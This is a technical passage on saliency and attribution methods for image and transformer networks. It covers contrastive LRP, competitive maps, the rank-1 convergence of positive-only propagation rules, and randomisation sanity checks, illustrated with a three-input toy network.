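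Dividing the penalty equally also gives too little weight to the classes most similar to the target. With 1,000 classes, each non-target class receives only 1/999 of the penalty. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar. Iwana and colleagues found that contrastive LRP worked poorly for the water ouzel, one of about 60 kinds of bird in ImageNet.

The negated version can explain hidden neurons as well as classes. Gu and colleagues applied it to eight neurons in a fully connected layer of VGG16, an image network, using a picture the network labelled "toyshop". Ordinary LRP produced almost the same map for all eight. The contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda, although two neurons shared the tiger. Giving the other neurons equal shares would make less sense here, since together they do not represent the opposite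 of one neuron.

### Weighting rivals by their probability

Softmax-gradient LRP, the method that Iwana and colleagues propose, gives each rival a penalty in proportion to its probability. If the target class t has probability pₜ and a rival n has probability pₙ, the starting relevances are

pₜ(1 − pₜ) for the target and −pₜpₙ for each rival.

These are the derivatives of pₜ with respect to the logits. They add up to zero, so the penalties together equal the target's relevance, as in contrastive LRP. The method then applies the z-plus rule and truncates the final map at zero.

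In the example, A starts with 0.197, B with almost −0.197 and C with −0.00007. Before truncation, the map is about (0, 0.049, −0.049). Dividing by A's starting value gives x₂ a score of 0.25, so adding C makes almost no difference. Iwana and colleagues found that, for a picture of a spider's web, their method removed the spider almost entirely from the "spider web" map.

They also report that the maps were poor when the target object filled the whole image and when it was only a minor part, as with "chocolate sauce" on a dessert. Contrastive LRP fails in the same two cases. They attribute these failures to the other classes overwhelming the target. Giving the target and its rivals equal totals cannot prevent this, because the subtraction takes place at each pixel. If a pixel receives 2 units for the target and 3 for the rivals, its final score is zero, even if the target has plenty of relevance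 elsewhere. For a minor object, weighting by probability may make the problem worse, since the classes that dominate the picture get most of the weight in the subtraction.

Wang and Wang arrive at the same weights from a different direction and apply them to many attribution methods. Let φₜ be the ordinary map for the target. Their weighted contrast is

φₜ − Σₛ αₛφₛ, with αₛ = exp(yₛ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ),

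where yₛ is the logit of class s and both sums run over the rivals only. The weights are thus a softmax over the other classes. For the gradient, this equals the gradient of the target's probability up to a constant factor. By the chain rule, the gradient of pₜ is pₜ(1 − pₜ) times the target logit's gradient, minus pₜpₛ times the gradient of each rival's logit. Taking out the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) leaves each rival with a weight of pₛ/(1 − pₜ), which is αₛ. A user can therefore obtain the contrastive map in one backward pass by starting from the softmax probability instead of the logit.

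Two simpler options are to subtract the average map of all rivals (mean contrast) or the map of the strongest rival alone (max contrast). For gradient times input in the three-class network, they compare as follows:

| Subtracted from the map for A | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Mean of B and C | −0.75 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Strongest rival (B) | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B and C, weighted by softmax | 0.00 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

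Mean contrast turns x₁ into evidence against A because C depends heavily on it. With many classes, mean contrast tends to have no visible effect. Wang and Wang found that it left Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged in a network with 200 bird classes, because the rivals' positive and negative scores cancelled out. Max contrast made the maps of the two leading classes exact opposites and ignored the third class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the leading class, a groove-billed ani, and the third, a shiny cowbird. Only the weighted map showed that the head supported the cowbird more than the ani.

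Wang and Wang also made tiny changes to the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, in the directions given by each type of map. Across nine networks, following the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the networks' accuracy more than following the ordinary gradient. Increases in the logit did not coincide with increases in probability or accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reproduced this pattern after correcting an equation and tripling the published limit on the changes. They consider the result unsurprising, because a map made from the gradient of the probability should be good at raising the probability. The experiment therefore confirms that logits and probabilities need separate explanations but doesn't show which explanation is more faithful.

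The contrast also fades when the network is confident. Eriksson and colleagues saw no difference between the ordinary and the weighted Grad-CAM maps when the second class had a probability close to zero. The remaining probability is then often spread over many classes, whose maps largely cancel out, as in mean contrast. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that the softmax gradient approaches zero as the target's probability approaches 1, but this shrinks all the scores equally, so it cannot change the pattern of the map.

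Researchers disagree about how useful the softmax output is as a starting point for attribution. Gupta and Arora (2019) report in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that its gradients did not lead to good methods. Wang and Wang conclude that maps from the logit locate objects better, while maps from the softmax probability separate classes better, and they recommend choosing according to the purpose.

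Recent methods focus on similar classes instead of weighting all rivals. *CASE* (2025) subtracts gradient components that the target shares with classes the network often confuses with it. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference yₜ − γy_d between the target's logit and that of a similar class d. In its example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, the contrast moves the highlight from the body to the wings. The user sets the strength of the contrast with γ. A value of 0 gives the ordinary map, and the default of 0.6 keeps some of the shared evidence. For A against B, this default would leave x₁ with a score of 0.6 in the gradient times input map.

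*Finer-CAM* subtracts before it truncates, and the order affects the result. Subtracting the complete gradient times input maps gives (0, 1.5, −1.5). Truncating the maps first would give (1.5, 1, 0) for A and (1.5, 0, 1) for B, with a difference of (0, 1, −1). That difference omits the 0.5 by which x₂ lowers B's score, even though lowering B's score also helps A win.

### Competition for each input element

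Gupta and Arora replace subtraction with a competition between classes for each input element. They noticed that gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3 showed the digit clearly whichever class was being explained, and that the same pixels often had positive scores for several classes. They treat the scores as votes, which are comparable across classes because each class's scores add up to its logit. The sum equals the logit exactly only in networks without biases, but they found that the two were roughly linearly related in a VGG-19 network with biases.

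In competitive gradient times input, a class wins an element if its score there is positive and the highest of any class's, or negative and the lowest. The map keeps the explained class's full score for each element it won and sets all other elements to zero. Unlike c-EB, the method keeps negative scores, so a map can show evidence against the class.

Classes A and B tie for x₁ with 1.5 each. The written definition requires a higher score, so it would remove x₁ from A's map, but the published algorithm accepts ties and would return the whole map, (1.5, 1, −0.5). When C is added, with the map (3, 1, 0), it outscores A on x₁ and ties with it on x₂, so the algorithm returns (0, 1, −0.5). A class with a probability below 0.0001 has removed the highest-scoring element from A's map. Competition ignores probabilities, so the objection to equal penalties applies here too.

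Competition is also more abrupt than subtraction. If an element scores 1.5 for the target and 1.4 for a rival class, subtraction leaves 0.1, but competition keeps the full 1.5. If the rival's score rises to 1.6, competition sets the element to zero. Small changes in the network can therefore add or remove a prominent part of the map.

Competitive LRP applies the same comparison between classes to LRP scores, and its effect depends on the propagation rule. With the z-plus rule, the maps are (2.25, 0.75, 0) for A and (1.5, 0, 0.5) for B. A wins x₁ because each map sums to its class's logit and A's logit is higher, so the map for A doesn't change. Contrastive LRP would have cancelled the score at x₁ because it gives the two maps the same total.

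Gupta and Arora also estimate how much competition removes. If the gradients are random, each of k classes is equally likely to win an element with a positive score, so the chance of setting it to zero is 1 − 1/k. For 1,000 classes that is 99.9%, so the number of classes alone can produce a nearly blank map. They expect a trained network to lose less because its gradients are correlated with the input. They also estimate that if two classes each concentrate their scores on 20% of the pixels, those classes should compete for only about 4%. This assumes that the two sets of pixels are unrelated, but the maps of the handwritten 3 overlapped considerably.

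Contrastive token LRP checks shared elements by removing them. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) develops it for networks that classify online discussions, for example as true, false or unverified rumours. These networks represent each post as a node in a graph. A highlighted post can contain many words, so the method passes relevance further back to individual tokens.

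The method first makes one map per class with the epsilon rule. If a token has a positive score for both the predicted class and another class, the method removes the token's vector and runs the network again. It keeps the token only if the predicted class's logit falls more than the other classes' logits. It also discards every token with a negative score for the predicted class. The remaining tokens keep their original scores.

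If the three inputs were tokens, all three classes would share x₁. Removing it lowers A and B by 1.5 each and C by 3, so the method drops x₁. As in competitive gradient times input, an almost impossible class determines the result. Unlike the other contrastive methods, the removal check measures an actual change in the output, but it requires an extra forward pass for each shared token. It also resembles a deletion test, so a good score on such a test partly reflects how the method selects tokens.

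### Cancellation and truncation

Contrastive maps can become sparser through cancellation, which removes evidence that the classes share, and truncation, which deletes evidence against the explained class. The following table shows the two steps separately for A, leaving out C.

| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB for A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After subtracting "not A" | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
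| After truncation | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Gradient times input for A | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.22 |
| After subtracting B | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 |
| After truncation | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

For gradient times input, subtraction makes the map sparser because x₁ does not affect A's lead over B. Subtraction also removes x₁ from the EB map, but it lowers the Gini index because it reveals x₃, which the positive-only rule had hidden. Truncation hides x₃ again, so the whole increase in the index from 0.50 to 0.67 in the c-EB map comes from truncation.

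Setting x₃ to zero would raise A's lead from 1 to 2.5, and removing x₂ would lower it by the same amount. The truncated map shows that x₂ favoured A but omits the equally strong evidence against A from x₃.

This loss follows from how c-EB is constructed. If no probability is lost as it passes down through the layers, the maps for a class and its negated copy each sum to 1, so their difference sums to zero. The positive and negative scores therefore have equal total magnitude, and truncation deletes exactly half of the total absolute difference. The same applies to contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP if the layers conserve relevance.

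Wang and Wang avoid this loss by removing the final ReLU from Grad-CAM and showing negative scores in a second colour. When Eriksson and colleagues did the same, even the ordinary Grad-CAM maps in their examples had much larger negative areas than positive ones. They also adapted FullGrad, a method that adds the contributions of biases to a gradient map, and obtained scores that were negative everywhere, so truncation would have left those maps blank.

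## Mathematical analysis: why positive-only propagation loses class information

A contrastive method can only show class differences that are present in the maps it subtracts. Positive-only rules such as EB's shrink these differences in the layers below the output, which all classes share. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, applying such rules through many layers turns any starting signal into the same map, apart from its scale.

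### The rank-1 theorem

For each layer, the relevance shares of the z-plus rule form a non-negative matrix with one column per upper neuron and one row per lower neuron. If Z₁ is the matrix of the lowest layer and Zₙ that of the output layer, a starting signal v produces the map

R = Z₁Z₂…Zₙv.

A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single column c. One can then write it as cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples, and applying it to v gives

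cγᵀv = (γᵀv)c.

The term in brackets is a single number, so the choice of class can change the overall size or sign of the map but not the relative sizes of its scores. Most software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the difference in overall size.

The theorem gives conditions under which an infinite product A₁A₂A₃… of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix. The matrices must have bounded sizes and no columns of zeros, and the sequence must approach a limit (separately for each matrix size, if the sizes differ). The limit must have no columns of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is nonzero in both, which here means that two upper neurons pass relevance to entirely separate sets of lower neurons.

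The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. The columns of A₁ have no negative entries, so they span a cone within the positive region of the space. Multiplying by A₂ gives new columns that are weighted sums of the old ones with non-negative weights, so they lie inside the same cone. The same holds for each further matrix, so the widest angle can never grow. Sixt and colleagues show that it shrinks to zero under the stated conditions, which leaves a single direction. The argument fails for matrices with negative entries because subtracting one column from another can produce a vector outside the cone.

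The lowest layers have the most influence on the final direction, because their matrices come first in the product and determine the cone. Each matrix also depends on the activations, so a converged map still varies from image to image. It can trace edges and other low-level features accurately while containing almost no information about the class.

The theorem does not establish how fast a network of ordinary depth converges. To measure this, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as connecting only the channels at one location. With non-negative entries, the columns of the product aligned to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

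### The three-input network with more layers

In the three-input network, the EB maps for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The gradient-times-input maps, which keep the negative weights, have a similarity of only 0.36.

Now suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neurons in a middle layer, with more layers between them and the network's input. In each of these layers, a neuron passes half of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and a quarter to each of the other two. The propagation matrix then has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 everywhere else.

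| Further layers | EB map for A | EB map for B | Cosine similarity | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.75, 0, 0.25) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.438, 0.313, 0.250) | (0.438, 0.250, 0.313) | 0.989 | 0.063 |
| 2 | (0.359, 0.328, 0.313) | (0.359, 0.313, 0.328) | 0.9993 | 0.016 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the maps by a factor of four, and both maps approach equal scores everywhere. If the layers had only positive weights, a signed rule would use the same matrices, and the similarity would be a property of the network itself. Real networks also have negative weights, and the positive-only rule causes the distortion by dropping them before it calculates the shares.

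The map for "not A" is the same as the map for B in this network, so c-EB gives (0, 0.25, 0), (0, 0.063, 0) and (0, 0.016, 0) for the three rows. After rescaling to full brightness, all three maps show only the second position, even though its value in the last row is less than 2% of A's initial relevance. The Gini index of the EB map for A falls from 0.50 to 0.13 and then 0.03, while that of the c-EB map stays at 0.67. A contrastive map can therefore remain as sparse as possible while the class difference behind it almost disappears. After about a dozen such layers, the difference would be about as small as the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic.

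### Dense layers and convolutions

Fully connected (dense) layers converge fastest because any two of their neurons have the same inputs. A neuron in a convolutional layer covers only a small patch of the layer below, so two distant neurons share no inputs and their columns are at right angles. 1×1 convolutions, which combine the channels at a single location, converge only locally. The mix of channels at each location becomes fixed, but some locations can still receive more relevance than others. The patches of 3×3 convolutions overlap, so relevance gradually spreads across the image and the whole map converges, though more slowly than in dense layers.

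The size of the layer also matters. The last group of convolutional layers in ResNet-50 works on a 7×7 grid, so three 3×3 convolutions in a row let a neuron in the centre cover the whole grid. Sixt and colleagues found considerable global convergence in these layers.

### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagate both down using the method's own rule, and calculate the cosine similarity between the results at each lower layer. A value near 1 means the rule has almost erased the difference between two unrelated starting signals. The ratio of the two largest singular values of the matrix product would also measure convergence, but it takes a lot of computation for matrices this large.

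The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 images and five random vectors per image. Every method reached a similarity of at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT and LRP-z, the signed rule that equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. Alpha-beta LRP still converged with α = 2 and β = 1, so restoring some negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

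In convolutional layers, the measure compares the channels at each location separately. A value near 1 means that the detail at each location no longer depends on the starting signal, but the overall brightness of different regions could still vary with the class. The measure therefore has to be read together with tests that change the class being explained. In those tests, z-plus maps for the whole image also stayed nearly identical.

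DeepLIFT, the other exception, explains the difference between the outputs for an image and for a reference input, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but relevance can switch between the two, as when negative relevance passes through a negative weight and becomes positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that each stream had its own chain of matrices, the method converged. This is good evidence that the exchange prevents convergence, since the rest of the method stayed the same. On ResNet-50, however, numerical problems spoiled the measurement in the lowest layers.

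Arras, Osman and Samek found in 2022 that z-plus maps highlighted the correct object when a network answered questions about simple scenes, and they suggested that convergence might dominate only in very deep networks. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* repeated their set-up with a network that answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. Explaining a wrong answer, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", did not visibly change the map, but asking a different question moved the highlight to other objects.

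This difference arises because the network combines a numerical code for the question with the visual features at every pair of locations. Changing the question therefore changes the activations, while changing only the answer does not. Because the features of relevant objects match the code better than those of other objects, a map can fall on the correct object even though it is nearly independent of the answer it is supposed to explain.

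### What subtraction at the output can restore

The mathematics supports the verdict of Sixt and colleagues that c-EB and contrastive LRP increase class sensitivity but do not solve the convergence problem. If the layers conserve relevance, the product of the matrices below the output has the form

C = c1ᵀ + E,

where c is the common direction, 1ᵀ adds up the entries of a signal, and E is the part that convergence has not yet removed. The signals for a class and its negated copy have equal totals, so the entries of their difference d add up to zero. Therefore

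Cd = c(1ᵀd) + Ed = Ed.

The subtraction removes the common direction and leaves only the remainder, which carries information about the class. An ordinary EB map also contains this information, but a much larger shared pattern obscures it. If the product had exactly rank 1, E would be zero and the contrastive map would be blank.

The remainder can be very small. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Sixt and colleagues scaled the z-plus maps for "King Charles spaniel" and "Persian cat" to the range from 0 to 1, then subtracted the spaniel map from the cat map. They report an L1 norm (a measure of absolute size) of 0.000371 for the difference, and similar results for contrastive LRP.

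The subtraction cannot restore the hidden layers' negative weights or stop the remainder from converging. In the example above, every difference shrank at the same rate, so the pattern of the remainder survived. Real layers mix some neurons more than others. Suppose that the first two neurons each keep 0.5 of their relevance, pass 0.4 to each other's position and send 0.1 to the third, while the third keeps 0.8 and sends 0.1 to each of the others. Two such layers have the following effect on the contrast for A and on another one:

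| Difference at the start | After two layers | Truncated and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25, −0.25) | (0.0600, 0.0625, −0.1225) | (0.96, 1, 0) |
| (0.25, 0, −0.25) | (0.0625, 0.0600, −0.1225) | (1, 0.96, 0) |

The cosine similarity between the two contrasts rises from 0.5 to 0.9997. The layers have almost erased the difference between the first two positions, so both contrasts now show mainly what separates them from the third. With enough layers, contrastive maps therefore also converge, towards the pattern that fades most slowly. Sixt and colleagues likewise predicted that c-EB maps would become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

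### ReLU masks and pooling switches as a rival explanation

In AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, Gu and colleagues found almost identical LRP maps for the three most probable classes and for a random group of ten. They attributed this to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which record which neurons were active and which won each max-pooling group. These are the same for every class, so the same neurons receive nonzero relevance whichever class is explained. They argued that the maps display this shared pattern.

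Their observation is correct for most deep networks, but it doesn't explain why the scores are so similar. In the extended three-input network, all three positions have nonzero relevance for both classes after one further layer, as Gu and colleagues would expect, but two maps can be nonzero in the same places and still have very different scores. Gradient times input also depends on the same masks and switches, yet its maps did not converge. Sixt and colleagues reject the rival explanation, and their DeepLIFT experiment supports them, since separating the two signs was enough to cause convergence.

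The masks and switches still affect how a converged map looks, because they determine which entries of the propagation matrices are nonzero and so help to shape the common direction. This may be why the maps show recognisable objects, which makes the failure hard to notice in photographs that contain only one object.

### Criticism of Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition is the main theoretical argument for the z-plus rule. Its result depends on the root point, the reference point where a neuron's output is zero. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) says the root point is a free choice and suggests that a good one removes the object from the image.

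The choice of root changes which inputs receive relevance for A, whose logit in the three-input network is h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 1. The z-plus rule compares the actual values (4, 4) with the root (1, 4), so h₁ gets all 3 units of relevance. But the logit is also zero at (4, 10), and with that root h₁ gets nothing and h₂ gets −0.5 × (4 − 10) = 3 units. Propagating these units to the inputs gives (2.25, 0, 0.75), whereas the z-plus root gives (2.25, 0.75, 0), the same pattern as the map for B. Both decompositions are mathematically correct, because either lowering h₁ from 4 to 1 or raising h₂ from 4 to 10 would reduce the logit from 3 to 0.

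*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* generalises this objection to networks with many layers. A root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network's gradient is constant, because otherwise the approximation error is unbounded. If the root points are constant within each region, the decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root. If they vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any attribution map. The theory therefore permits the z-plus rule but gives no reason to prefer it to other rules.

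The usual rules also violate the linear-region requirement. The same paper computed root points for 1,000 random inputs in an untrained three-layer network. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.9% gave exactly the same output as the input, so those points could not explain that output. One small network can refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

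Gu and colleagues also criticise the assumption that each neuron's relevance equals its activation, which they say holds only in the last layer. They checked whether the neglected higher-order terms might cause the class insensitivity, and found that including them leads to the same rules. The theory remains influential despite these criticisms, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) still describes it as a common source of LRP rules.

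### Signed relevance and composite rules

Sixt and colleagues suggest passing negative relevance back, as DeepLIFT does. Signed rules have done well in tests where the correct answer was known in advance. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) planted signals in artificial graphs and trained networks to detect them. When the signal formed a hub, a pathway or a cascade, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a true node first and gave the true nodes 93–98% of the relevance. Both did better than the z-plus and alpha-beta rules.

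All the rules performed poorly on very sparse signals, ranking a true node first in only 27–33% of cases and giving the true nodes about a fifth of the relevance. The networks were only about 80% accurate on this task, compared with 100% on the others, so some of the errors may come from the networks rather than the rules.

Composite LRP combines LRP-z in the fully connected layers with an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended it as best practice for deep image networks. The combination makes sense given the theorem, because it keeps the negative weights in the layers that would otherwise converge fastest. Sarpong and Commey report that composites are more faithful in practice than any single rule, though some LRP rules can still give relevance to an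 input that has no effect on the output.

Composite rules only postpone the convergence. Passing the signed maps for A and B through the two layers with 0.5 on the diagonal raises their cosine similarity from 0.36 to 0.90 and then to 0.993. Convolutions mix the image less thoroughly, so class information lasts longer in practice. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the composite maps changed, but mostly in the brightness of parts of a fixed pattern.

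*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* explains this partial success. If the last convolutional layer has 8×8 locations, the signed rule above it can set the brightness of each cell in an 8×8 grid, while the z-plus rule below determines the detail inside each cell. A composite map can therefore separate a cat on the left of a photograph from a dog on the right, but is less suited to showing which details of the cat's face indicate its breed.

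This remedy works less well in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Just before that layer, global average pooling averages each channel over all locations and passes the same signal back to every location. The convolutions below then mix the small 7×7 grid. Composite LRP still converged globally in this network.

### Transformers

Attention rollout, a method for transformers, converges in a similar way. A transformer's attention matrix lists how much each token draws on every other token, and each row sums to 1. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the connections that bypass attention, and multiplies the results across layers.

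Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, used the Dobrushin coefficient to measure how similar the rows of this product become. The coefficient is half the largest total absolute difference between two rows, so it is zero when all rows are equal. For the matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal it is 0.25, and each layer multiplied the differences between the maps by this factor. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, where rollout gave every token nearly the same sources, but the share of the variation in age that the models explained stayed at 68–70%. Rollout leaves out much of the computation, including the value projections, which determine what information each token passes on.

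Biccari and colleagues warn that a rank-1 product is not evidence that a model has learned anything. Training did affect the row that all tokens came to share, whose scores were much less equal in trained models than in randomly initialised ones. A converged map can therefore depend on learned weights without distinguishing between the outputs it is meant to explain.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) attributes the loss of class information to summing over the paths that relevance takes. It extends EB's random walk to a two-player game in which crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The score is one player's total minus the other's, and the game reproduces the whole alpha-beta family. The paper compares distributions over complete paths by their Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no path in common. In the three-input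 network, all paths for A go through h₁ and all paths for B go through h₂, so the distance between the two distributions is 1 however many layers follow, even when the maps are almost the same. Similarly, the paper found that randomising a vision transformer's weights changed the paths completely but left part of the map's structure intact.

Attention layers multiply activations by each other, so even a method that keeps negative relevance needs a rule for dividing relevance between the factors. AttnLRP, an LRP variant for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the result depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. In either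 order, setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24.

You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values they multiply. On two sentiment datasets, CP-LRP's attributions matched the effect of removing individual tokens from BERT's input more closely than AttnLRP's did. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones.

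## Randomisation experiments: changing the weights or the class

The rank-1 theorem implies that positive-only rules lose most class information between the output and the input. If so, their maps should hardly change when someone replaces a network's top layers with random ones or explains a different class. Randomisation tests check this. They don't require knowing what the correct map looks like, so they avoid the problem of judging maps by their appearance.

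### How the tests work

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the standard versions of these tests. The main one compares maps of the same image from a trained network and from copies with random weights:

1. Make a map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map for the same class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no learned weights are left.
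4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first one.

This procedure is called cascading randomisation. For Inception v3, a large image network, it took 17 steps, one for each block of layers. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the learned weights in all the others, to find out which layers a map depends on.

In another test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a second network on them until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network can only do this by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If an attribution method produces similar maps for this network and a normally trained one, the maps cannot explain the relationship between images and labels.

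Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps with Spearman's rank correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and the correlation between histograms of edge directions. Spearman's correlation compares the order of the scores, either with their signs or as absolute values. SSIM compares the average, spread and pattern of scores in small patches, and equals 1 for identical maps.

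A method fails if its maps hardly change when the weights are randomised. An edge detector always fails because it traces the outlines in an image without using the network, although its output can look like a convincing explanation. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would also pass, so passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

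In the original experiments, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, failed. The result for gradient times input depended on the measure. After several blocks had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation of the absolute values was still high, but the correlation of the signed scores had fallen to zero almost immediately. Multiplying an image by random numbers explains both results, since the product keeps the image's outline but has random signs. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

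### Positive-only methods

Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test on many more propagation methods. A random output layer can make the explained logit negative, which reverses the sign of the whole LRP map. They therefore measured similarity with and without inverting the map, and kept the higher value.

The methods fell into two groups on VGG-16. In one, which included the z-plus rule and therefore EB, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. In the other, the attribution maps changed clearly. The methods divided the same way on ResNet-50.

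The simpler random-logit test leaves the network unchanged and compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The z-plus rule and the other converging methods again had an SSIM very close to 1, while the remaining methods had 0.4 to 0.8. An EB map for an arbitrary wrong label would therefore look almost the same as the map for the correct label.

Sixt and colleagues also corrected the earlier results for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that its maps never changed, however much of the network they randomised. That result was partly due to a bug in their code, which kept the maps identical when the early layers became random. In the new runs, the maps stayed the same when only the output layer was random, so guided backpropagation ignores the later layers but not the whole network.

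### Passing by going blank

Gupta and Arora designed their competitive methods to pass these tests. When they randomised any single layer of VGG-19, even just the output layer, the competitive gradient times input map became almost blank, while the ordinary map still showed the bird in the photograph. On VGG-16, competitive LRP removed much of the outline that ordinary LRP kept. They also trained an AlexNet on shuffled digit labels to over 98% accuracy. Gradient times input still clearly showed a handwritten 3, but the competitive version did not. They judged these maps by eye and reported no similarity scores.

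A blank map after randomisation is weak evidence that the trained map was faithful, because competition among 1,000 classes produces a blank map whenever the gradients are random, regardless of which pixels the trained map highlighted. In the trained networks, the predicted class had a logit two to four times as high as the others. Gupta and Arora report a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between that class's gradient and the image, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated vectors of 10,000 elements. Randomisation removes this correlation, so most of the map disappears.

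The blank map therefore does show that the explained class has lost its lead in the network, but a single number could show the same thing. An edge detector that displayed its output only when the network was confident would also go blank once random weights made the network unsure, so it would pass the test without identifying any evidence.

Contrastive maps can pass the test for a different reason. In the three-input network, suppose the weights from h₁ and h₂ to A are randomised to −0.3 and 0.8. The EB map changes from (0.75, 0.25, 0) to (0.75, 0, 0.25), with a cosine similarity of 0.90, and the c-EB map changes from (0, 0.25, 0) to (0, 0, 0.25), with a similarity of 0. After two of the mixing layers used earlier, the EB maps are almost identical, so EB clearly fails the test. The c-EB maps still have a similarity of 0, so c-EB passes perfectly even though its maps contain hardly any relevance.

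The example also shows why one random draw is not enough. If the new weights happen to have the same signs as the old ones, the c-EB map doesn't change, because normalisation removes the difference in their sizes.

### Completeness and soundness

Arushi Gupta and Sanjeev Arora later studied the related question of whether hiding pixels can by itself create evidence. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) start from a common test, which keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest, turns the rest grey, and checks whether the network gives the same label. They found that the shape of the grey area can affect the network's output. For one photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. A mask optimised for "frog" raised this to about 0.71, averaged over every possible number of visible pixels.

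They therefore require a method to produce a map for every label and score it on two properties. Let f be the network's probability for a label on the full image, and g the average probability for that label as the map's pixels appear in order of rank. Then

completeness = min(g / f, 1) and soundness = min(f / g, 1).

A map is complete if it can justify a label to which the network gives a high probability, and sound if it cannot justify one to which the network gives a low probability. Completeness in this sense differs from conservation, which some authors also call completeness. Each image receives the score of its worst-scoring label.

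In one of their examples, the network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One method's maps reach averages of 0.70 and 0.29, so both labels have perfect completeness, but soundness for "desktop computer" is about 0.44. A version that favours smoother masks reaches 0.65 and 0.15, which lowers completeness for "desk" to 0.97 and raises soundness for "desktop computer" to about 0.89.

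These scores do not replace a class-sensitivity test. One published method made a mask for the most probable label and reused it for every other label, which gave it a soundness of 0.84, equal to the best in the comparison. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. An EB map that looks the same for every class could gain soundness in the same way. Gradient times input scored 0.56 for completeness and 0.80 for soundness, against 0.38 and 0.69 for a random map.

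To fix this, they measure completeness separately for wrong labels that the network gives a probability of at least 0.01. They left competitive maps out of their main comparison, but the measure would suit these maps well. If a competitive map goes blank for a class with real support, such as the desktop computer, the competition has removed evidence that the network used.

### Noise and unchanged activations

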